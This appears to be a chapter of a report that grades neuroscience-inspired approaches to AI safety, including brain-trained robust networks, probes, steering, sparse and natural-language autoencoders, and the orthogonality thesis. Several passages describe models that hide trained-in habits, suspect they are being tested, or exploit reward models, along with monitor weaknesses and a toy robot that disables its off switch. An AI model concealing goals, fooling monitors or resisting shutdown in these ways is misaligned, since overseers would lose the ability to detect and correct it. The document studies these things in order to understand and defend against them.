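People can recognise a chihuahua in a photograph even if somebody has slightly altered the pixels. An image-recognition network may fail to. In an example from the roadmap, a change too small to see makes a network confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker searches for the change τ to a picture x that does most to increase the network's error on the correct label y:

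maximise loss(f(x + τ), y), changing no pixel by more than ε.

Here f is the network. The colour values of a pixel run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 3/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to three steps, a difference people can hardly notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate pictures altered in this way during training and train the network to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation and tends to make the network less accurate on normal pictures.

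Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried using mice instead. They showed mice 5,100 grey photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Then they trained a network to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

L_task measures the network's mistakes in classifying pictures. L_similarity measures how far its internal activity differs from the mice's, and α sets how much that difference counts. Li and colleagues didn't try to match neurons with network units one by one. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the mice's responses to the two were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how similar the network's were. The penalty for a pair was

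[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²,

where arctanh is a function that stretches the ends of the scale. Suppose the mice respond quite similarly to a fox and a wolf (0.6), but the network doesn't (0.2). The penalty is then (0.69 − 0.20)², or about 0.24. Training adjusts the weights so that the fox and the wolf produce more similar activity in the network, unless this would cost too much accuracy in classification.

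A neuron may respond differently each time a mouse sees the same picture. Li and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict each neuron's typical response, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. When they used the raw recordings, most of the benefit disappeared.

With the cleaned-up data, the method worked well against random noise. At the highest noise level, an ordinary network classified about 20% of the test pictures correctly and the mouse-trained one about 50%. The method helped much less against deliberate attacks. The typical change an attacker needed to make to fool the network, as a fraction of the range from black to white, rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.029, more than eight times larger. Li and colleagues also tried a randomised version of the similarity data, which still raised the figure from 0.0025 to 0.003,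 so about half of the small improvement did not depend on what the mice saw. The mouse data did help against several types of attack, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the type used in training.

### From mice to monkeys, and then to no brain at all

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first compared 30 networks. The better a network's activity predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the better it resisted weak attacks (correlation 0.85). They then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed model of this brain area. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, chosen to match published measurements, and it adds random noise like that of real neurons.

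They tested the new network on attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, and on 15 common kinds of damage to pictures, such as blur. It beat the ordinary network by 18% on a combined score, and the better of two existing defences by 3%. But each existing defence was still the best at the problem it was designed for, so adversarial training remained the strongest protection against attacks. The random noise accounted for much of the new network's resistance, but not all of it.

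In 2023, Joel Dapello and colleagues trained a network on recordings from 188 neurons in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of vision that helps identify objects. According to the roadmap, accuracy under attack rose by about 21% on pictures of the kind the monkeys had seen. On a different set of pictures, with an attack twice as strong, it rose by about 11%.

Mineault and colleagues object that most of these studies compare brain-trained networks with undefended ones, when the comparison that matters for safety is with adversarial training. They made that comparison in a simulation, using a robust artificial network (the "teacher") in place of the brain. On a simple digit-recognition task with little training data, an ordinary student network classified 45% of digits correctly under attack. A student also trained to match the teacher's internal activity got 62%, and one with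 adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point. In a test with photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as they added noise to the teacher's activity, which is discouraging because real brain recordings are very noisy. They concluded that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is "rather narrow".

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, kept the idea of matching but dropped the brain. Their teacher is a small artificial network that has learned to cope with damaged pictures, and their student, which may be 25 times larger, trains only on clean ones. The loss has nearly the same form as Li's:

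L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_rep,

where L_rep is lower the more similarly teacher and student represent a batch of pictures.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on pictures with damage such as noise, blur and spatter, but not on adversarial attacks. In one case, BIRD raised accuracy from 52% to 57.4%, while the best competing transfer method reached 55.4%. The largest gap between BIRD and the next best method in their main results is under three percentage points, although they advertise a gain of up to 16%. They did not compare BIRD with adversarial training. The nearest equivalent in their experiment was training the student directly on damaged pictures, and BIRD achieved on average between 16% and 33% of the improvement from that training.

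### Nobody knows why it works

In 2019, Li and colleagues wrote that the most important question was which aspects of the mouse data had helped. If researchers knew, they could build the principle into a network and stop recording mouse brain activity.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a popular explanation, that networks trained to resemble the brain resist attacks because they rely on different levels of detail in pictures. They trained networks to match activity in seven areas of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better, while random or mismatched brain data did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than the mouse study that the brain data contributed something useful. The more robust networks also relied more on medium-sized detail, which people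 use to recognise objects (the correlation was 0.98). But networks trained directly to rely on medium-sized detail became no more robust, and some became less so. Training networks to rely on coarse detail helped only modestly. The preference for certain kinds of detail is probably a side effect of whatever makes these networks robust.

Resembling the brain and resisting attacks don't always go together. Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were unusually good at predicting the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that such networks were no more similar to later visual areas in macaques than other networks were. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal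 cortex are about as easy to mislead as the units of an adversarially trained network. If so, some of people's resistance must come from other parts of the brain, and copying these neurons would not be enough to reproduce it.

The problem remains unsolved. According to the roadmap, the most robust networks for small pictures in late 2024 had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and were still worse than people. Reaching human level on a harder set of photographs would have taken vastly more computing power than training GPT-4. In May 2026, Shao and colleagues still described standard networks as "strikingly vulnerable".

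### Brain scans and language

Work on language mostly uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in the brain every second or two as a rough guide to neural activity. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained two existing speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, each with 90 million parameters, on fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of true stories from a radio show. The models received ten seconds of audio at a time and learned to predict activity at about 30,000 points in the regions that process sound and language.

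The tuned models predicted brain activity up to 50% better than the originals. For a new listener, researchers needed only a fifth as much fMRI data to match the accuracy of an untuned model. This helps neuroscientists, who would otherwise have to keep each volunteer in a scanner for hours. The models also improved on tasks that depend on meaning.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead made models less like the brain. They used three language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) and brain images of people reading a chapter of Harry Potter or stories from the same radio show. Training rewarded each model for predicting the words of the text and penalised it for containing information that could predict the readers' brain activity. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order. Both kinds of model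 had to remain equally good at predicting words.

On more than 200 language tests, the less brain-like models did worse overall, especially in grammar and meaning. For GPT-2 with the Harry Potter recordings, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With the radio stories, the results were inconsistent because the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Merlin and Toneva conclude that resembling the brain is necessary for competence in language. A more mundane explanation is that activity in a reader's brain reflects what the words mean, so a model that loses everything related to that activity also loses some information about meaning. Their comparison with jumbled images doesn't rule this out.

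### Two meanings of "alignment"

These papers call what they measure "brain alignment". For each point in the brain, the score is

corr(ŷ, y),

where y is the measured activity, ŷ is the activity that a simple formula predicts from the model's internal state, and corr is the correlation between them. "Representational alignment" is a broader term for similarity between the ways in which two systems, such as a person and an AI, represent things. Neither is alignment in the sense of pursuing what people intend.

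Suppose a swindler and an honest accountant both read the sentence "Your savings are safe with me." Both have to recognise the words and work out the grammar, so activity in the language regions of their brains will be quite similar. A model with excellent brain alignment could predict much of that activity in either reader, but this would not show what either reader, or the model, would do with the money.

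Merlin and Toneva mention that researchers hope brain-aligned models will be safer and more trustworthy, citing the roadmap. Their own tests covered linguistic skill, so the results neither support nor undermine that hope. If anything, brain-tuning has so far made models more capable.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question of values in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They trained BERT and two similar models on people's answers to moral questions, on fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements, or on both. The training did not significantly improve the match between the models' activity and the brain recordings. There may have been too little data, as Mineault and colleagues suggest, but a better match would still not have shown whether the models behaved more morally.

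### The case for more data

Mineault and colleagues want much larger datasets. They recommend recording each volunteer for at least ten hours, partly to average out noise, and scanning people while they play games that involve cooperation, ethics and inferring what other people are thinking. They also want neuroscientists to record how brains respond to adversarial pictures. Existing studies mostly use unaltered pictures, so their data don't directly show how a brain responds to attempts to fool it.

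Proponents' best argument is that brain recordings might provide labels for states that behaviour can hide, such as intent, malice or sycophancy. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in GPT-4o shows why this might help. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be partly aware that it is flattery, and a recording might reveal this when the click doesn't. This would require knowing what flattery looks like in a scan, but not understanding the whole brain.

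Researchers can also ask people questions instead of recording their brains. The roadmap puts speech at about 39 bits of information per second, while the best results it lists for brain recordings are about 13 for electrodes inside the brain and about 7 for fMRI. Recordings are therefore worth the expense mainly when people can't or won't say what researchers need to know. Even in vision, cheaper data can have similar benefits. In one experiment, people clicked on the important parts of pictures, and networks trained on the clicks became harder to attack and more similar to neurons in the inferior temporal cortex.

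More data would not answer the basic objection that seeing the world more accurately does not give an AI better goals. A drone that always recognizes a chihuahua can use this skill to rescue the dog or to chase it. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, argues that neuroscience could help with more than perception. People understand what others mean by ambiguous instructions and balance several rewards at once, and AI might learn from how their brains do it. But the essay acknowledges that scientists know little about how people do these things. Even if they knew more, the resulting AI might understand people without caring about them, like the sociopaths Byrnes described.

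The objection is weaker for AIs that check other AIs. Robustness doesn't show what an AI's goals are, but a checker is of little use if a tiny change to its input can fool it. A reward model has a similar weakness, because an AI in training may find answers that fool the reward model into giving high scores.

### Verdict

Training on brain recordings gets a (b) for oversight. This is generous, because the experiments produced more robust image classifiers, and the researchers did not use them to check other AI systems. For value specification it gets a (d), since Karpov and colleagues' attempt failed and better perception doesn't give a system a goal. Brain-tuned language models get a (d) for both tasks, though they are already useful in neuroscience.

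Engineers developed adversarial training without studying the brain, and it still protects better than training on brain data against the attacks it targets. The gains from brain data are also weak evidence for the understand-first premise, because researchers obtained them without understanding why the data helped. BIRD applied an idea from this work, that a system's behaviour depends on how it groups things, without using any brain data. The premise would look much stronger if Shao's group or another discovered what makes the later visual areas so helpful and engineers could then build it into a network directly.

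## Interpretability methods taken from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have spent more than a century studying networks of cells that nobody designed, and AI researchers now have a similar problem. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compared the two in 2023. Researchers know the simple arithmetic that each unit of a language model performs, but not why the combined arithmetic produces the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists likewise can't explain how firing neurons produce a thought. The NeuroAI roadmap therefore proposed interpreting AI with methods from neuroscience. AI companies already use versions of several of these methods, which makes them the strongest candidates for transfer from neuroscience to AI oversight.

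### Decoding

In 2005 the neuroscientists Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong showed people striped patterns at eight angles while an fMRI scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. They fitted a simple statistical model to some of the scans and used it to identify from new scans which angle a person was looking at, a method neuroscientists call decoding.

A linear probe does the same for a language model. Suppose a company wants to know when users are asking for help with a cyberattack:

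1. Its engineers collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They run the prompts through the model and record its activations, the list of numbers that one of its middle layers produces for each token.
3. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the formula below gives high values for harmful prompts and low values for harmless ones.
4. When a new prompt scores above a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm.

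P(harmful) = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and n is the number of tokens. The product w·xⱼ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1.

A probe uses activations the model already calculates, so it adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at spotting cyberattack prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the doubtful 8% gave the fewest errors. Google now uses probes informed by this work in the public version of Gemini.

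Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten ask for malware and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so the harmless text outweighs the malware request. Kramár and colleagues got better results with designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens. They had less success against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works, and they doubt that anyone can fully stop such attackers.

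Anthropic tested a similar combination in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), pairing a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier. Together they worked better than a set of classifiers that used more compute and had no probe. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each caught some of what the other missed. On its own, the probe wrongly flagged more harmless science questions.

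The most impressive figures come from the AI company Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 adjustable weights, built for Beam, a model with 501 billion. The probe is more elaborate than a linear one because it carries information forward from earlier tokens. When set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text, and it slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%. In a replay of a red-teaming company's attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But replayed attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

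These monitors mainly protect against people who misuse an AI. There is less evidence on detecting when the AI itself is deceiving people, which is the concern of someone who fears takeover. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model was arguing deceptively for a plausible but wrong answer to a factual question. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason step by step. They found no single "lie" signal to monitor, because between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in a model's activations revealed deception.

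The improvement with size is encouraging, but a probe has to learn from labelled examples. Researchers can easily produce examples of a model defending a wrong answer. They have no examples of a highly capable AI secretly planning to take control, and a probe trained on the first kind of example might not detect the second.

### Lesions and stimulation

Decoding shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. A probe for harmful requests might be detecting rude words instead. Neuroscientists have long dealt with this problem by interfering with the brain or studying damage to it. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could say little except "tan". Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that people need that region to speak.

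The equivalent in AI is ablation, in which researchers set the output of part of a network to zero, or to its average value, and see what the network can no longer do. Allen Newell is usually credited with bringing the word into AI from biology in the 1970s.

Stimulation also has an equivalent. In 1990 William Newsome's group at Stanford passed small currents through groups of cells in monkeys' brains that respond to movement in a particular direction. When the monkeys watched a cloud of drifting dots, the current made them more likely to report movement in that direction. AI researchers do something similar by adding a steering vector to a model's activations h:

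h → h + αv, where v = (average h on prompts of one kind) − (average h on prompts of the opposite kind).

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The auditors took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a matched prompt that didn't. They then subtracted this difference while the model worked through nine alignment tests, a more precise intervention than neuroscientists can make in a person's brain. On the three tests where the model had shown noticeable suspicion, the suspicion fell steadily as the auditors subtracted more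 of the difference.

### Sparse coding

Decoding and stimulation work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. They could look for what else is in a network by studying one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons.

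The best-known method for separating such combinations comes from research on vision. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested that the brain might represent each scene with as few active cells as possible. They wrote a program that learned a set of small patterns from nature photographs and had to rebuild each piece of a photograph from only a few of them. The patterns it learned closely resembled the edges that real cells respond to, although Olshausen and Field had not built any information about edges into the program.

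The objective, in the form that AI researchers now use, is to minimise

L = ‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

Olshausen and Field used a piece of a photograph as x, while for a language model x is a list of activations. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, such as "this text is in Hebrew", and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The first part of the formula is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, scaled by λ. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every dᵢ long and every fᵢ tiny.

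Suppose a tiny network has to keep track of three topics (dogs, rain and money) with only two neurons. It can give them directions that point to 3, 11 and 7 o'clock on a clock face:

- dogs = (1, 0)
- rain = (−0.5, 0.866)
- money = (−0.5, −0.866)

The first neuron's activity goes up for dogs and down for both rain and money, so no simple label would fit it. A text about rain, at strength 2, produces the activity (−1, 1.732). "Rain 2" reproduces this exactly, but so do "dogs 1, rain 3, money 1" and endless other combinations, because the three directions sum to zero. The reconstruction error is zero for all of them, but the penalty differs. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for "rain 2" and 0.5 for "dogs 1, rain 3, money 1", so the objective is lower for rain alone.

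The example also shows two weaknesses. The method tends to underestimate the strength of features, because "rain 1.95" scores slightly better than "rain 2": the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Also, a text equally about all three topics gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them, so the method works only if most features are absent most of the time.

In 2021 Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun applied this idea to a language model. Two years later, several groups did the same with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that calculate all the fᵢ in one pass instead of searching for the best ones each time. Anthropic split a 512-neuron layer of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People still had to name the features by looking at what activated them, so they could make the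 same mistake as the engineers who labelled the household robot's entry 41 "sadness".

### Searching models for hidden behaviour

An auditor tries to discover what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for this job. They gave 56 language models hidden habits, such as flattering users or being loyal to a particular country, and trained the models not to reveal them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden habit.

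With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had another AI write a large variety of opening texts, which the suspect model continued. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that used a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they did not help with the harder ones.

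The agent, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. Some tools produced useful evidence that it ignored or failed to distinguish from noise. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools. Still, an auditor with limited time would have done better to ask the audited model more varied questions than to examine its internals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a different method, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a description in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of text in place of the list of features.

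When researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed suspicions of being tested on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned any suspicion in its answers. An early version of the model once answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers then looked for a cause in the training data and found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in other languages.

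The descriptions sometimes include plainly false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than specifics. They also checked a description by steering the model. The model seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned the edited text back into activations, and pushed the model in that direction. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

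Their own auditing contest targeted a model that secretly exploited the biases of reward models. AI agents with natural language autoencoders could find the underlying cause even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that had taught the model to misbehave, but failed with one trained on other text. The tool therefore seems to have been little more than a complicated way of searching those documents.

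### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had turned to sparse autoencoders to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist. He had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he writes that he now thinks he and others misread it. The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

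Cammarata found something similar in language models. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it arbitrary. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He warns that the figure depends on how one distinguishes one job from two.

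In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

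Other work supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model that they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy.

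That result came from a single model, so the forum account inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With the same rise in error allowed, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if every neuron made sense by itself, people would have to read more of them as models grew.

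Critics also doubt how much has changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's evidence, since someone can understand a model's individual parts without understanding how they work together.

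If Cammarata is right, the most sophisticated method taken from neuroscience was partly a detour. But neuroscientists have used his alternative too. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the edge-detecting cells by recording one cell at a time and testing what it responded to.

Individual neurons can be useful for oversight. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model, neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it.

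### The game-playing microprocessor

A network that is easy to record from can still be hard to explain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that people already understood. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and disable any of them.

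Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two, because the games use the chip's general operations differently. Each of these transistors carries out a small step in such an operation, such as adding two numbers, so a neuroscientist who concluded that one was specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no special role in producing brightness. Other methods identified a few real features, such as the chip's clock signal. None of the methods led to anything like an engineer's account of how the chip stores numbers and follows instructions.

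Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, as people who are optimistic about interpretability often point out. Researchers can record every unit, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Jonas and Kording could do the same with their chip, but the neuroscience methods they used still didn't adequately explain how it worked.

There are better reasons to expect these methods to reveal more about language models. The chip's games were in its software, so there was no reason to expect its transistors to correspond to anything in Donkey Kong. Training, however, shapes a network's units around the things it has to predict. Researchers can also test an explanation on new text, as Tigges and colleagues did. Oversight often requires much less than an explanation. For example, a decoder trained on the chip's activity could probably have distinguished Donkey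 Kong from Pitfall without anyone knowing how either game worked.

AI companies have been moving towards this more modest aim. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders did. Smith and colleagues later announced that the team was giving up on full reverse-engineering. Lindsey explains that Anthropic now needs interpretability for immediate problems, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of the monitors it uses on this method. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

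### Would engineers have found these methods anyway?

AI researchers would almost certainly have developed probes without neuroscience. Probes use logistic regression, which statisticians were using decades before anyone decoded a brain scan, and neuroscientists took their own decoders from statistics and machine learning. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, two machine-learning researchers who introduced them in 2016. Computational linguists were training similar classifiers on language networks at about the same time.

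Ablation takes its name from biology, but mechanics use the same method when they unplug a part to see what stops working. Steering has a closer parallel in neuroscience, brain stimulation, but AI researchers were already adding and subtracting lists of numbers that stand for words by 2013, when a team at Google showed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

Sparse coding is the strongest example of an interpretability method taken from neuroscience, and Olshausen's part in the 2021 work makes the connection unusually clear. It also began with a theory about the brain rather than a technique. But engineers and statisticians were working on similar mathematics. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published a method for describing a signal with a few patterns from a large collection, and in 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani published the lasso, which uses the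 same kind of penalty. Olshausen and Field added the important step of learning the patterns from the data. Somebody else would probably have done this within a few years, though perhaps not with such a striking result.

The theory behind sparse coding is also a theory of how the visual cortex represents pictures efficiently, not of intelligence. A sparse autoencoder would work just as well on a language model even if that theory were wrong about the brain.

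### Verdict

Probes, steering and ablation each get an (a) for oversight. Google uses probes to protect a product with a huge number of users, Anthropic's auditors used steering on a model the company was about to release, and researchers routinely use ablation to check whether part of a network does what they think it does. Sparse autoencoders get a (b) because Anthropic has tried them in audits of its own models, but auditors in controlled comparisons have done about as well without them. Natural language autoencoders would get an (a), but they come from language models rather than neuroscience. All the methods borrowed from neuroscience get a (d) for value specification. Steering, for example, can push a model towards honesty, but somebody has to decide that the model should be honest.

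These are the best grades of any family so far, but they give little support to the premise that understanding must come first. Probes have been the most useful method and draw the least on brain research, while sparse autoencoders, which draw on it the most, have helped auditors the least. The tools also became useful while nobody could fully explain the networks, which is the reverse of the order the premise requires.

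## Whether a general theory of intelligence yields alignment as a special case

Scientists often solve a practical problem by solving a more general one. Anyone who knows Newton's laws can work out where a cannonball will land without a separate theory of cannonballs. A theory of intelligence might do the same for alignment:

1. An aligned AI is one kind of intelligent system.
2. A general theory of intelligence would cover every kind of intelligent system.
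3. So anyone who had the theory would know how to build an aligned AI.

This sufficiency argument is separate from the claim that a theory has to come first, because a theory could be necessary and still leave most of the work undone. Johannes Mayer, who wants to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, holds a weaker version: he accepts that a deep understanding of intelligence would not solve alignment automatically, but thinks it would make the problem "a lot more tractable". Another participant in his discussion with Steven Byrnes expected any formal definition of alignment to depend on a formal theory of intelligence, much as the definition of a tetrahedron depends on a theory of space.

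That may well be true, but it doesn't justify step 3. An architect can use geometry to define a tetrahedron exactly and work out how much steel it needs, but not to find out whether the client wants one.

### Two robots and one theory

If a theory is true of every intelligent agent, aligned or not, then everything that follows from it is also true of every agent. A statement that is true of aligned agents but false of misaligned ones therefore can't follow from the theory, so someone who knew only the theory couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

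For example, a robot is carrying medicine. It is two steps from the clinic that ordered the medicine and four steps from a black-market dealer. It multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step it takes to get there, and goes wherever the discounted reward is higher.

| Reward at clinic | Reward at dealer | Value of clinic | Value of dealer | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31 | Dealer |
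| 2 | 1 | 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 | 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66 | Clinic |

A single theory of planning describes both robots perfectly. It implies that a robot will choose the dealer if the reward there is more than about 1.23 times the reward at the clinic. That is worth knowing, but somebody still has to find out what the rewards are, or set them.

Suppose there is an even chance that somebody will switch each robot off before it arrives, and the robot can prevent this by spending one extra step disabling the switch. For the robot bound for the dealer, the expected value is 0.5 × 1.31 = 0.66 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.18 if it disables it. For the robot bound for the clinic, the figures are 0.81 and 1.46. The theory therefore implies that both robots will disable the switch, including the one with the right destination.

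### Orthogonality and its critics

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the general version of this point with his "orthogonality thesis", that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it was. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant AI could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed for some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long.

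An AI's behaviour can still be predictable if the thesis is true. Bostrom suggested that people could predict an AI's goals if they knew what its designers had managed to build into it, or if it was a faithful copy of a particular person. They could also predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goals, because almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and acquire resources. He called this "instrumental convergence", and the robots' treatment of the switch is an example. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a similar claim, that agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power if they were good at choosing means to ends. A general theory of intelligence could supply predictions like these, but predicting an AI's goals from its design or origin requires facts about that particular AI.

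Critics often complain that the orthogonality thesis shows too little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the published papers establish only that an AI with strange motives is conceivable, which is no reason to think that real AI will be unsafe. Bostrom had made a similar point in a footnote that distinguishes what is logically possible from what is practically easy. This is a fair criticism of forecasts of doom, but the sufficiency argument is about all possible intelligent systems, so one conceivable exception is enough to refute it.

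Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the usual argument for existential risk from AI. They say people fear superintelligence because of its general intelligence, but orthogonality concerns only instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A theory of instrumental intelligence can leave goals out, but a theory of general intelligence might have to explain how a mind judges its own goals, and would then be more useful for alignment.

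Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, makes a more serious criticism in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She accepts that agents with very strange goals could exist but doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't. Simple agents can't have the tidy preferences that decision theory assumes. Smarter agents also revise their picture of what exists, and their old goals may not fit the new picture. People who think hard about ethics often change what they care about. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues on practical grounds that a mind equally good at pursuing any goal would be much less efficient, so real designs will probably suit some goals better than others.

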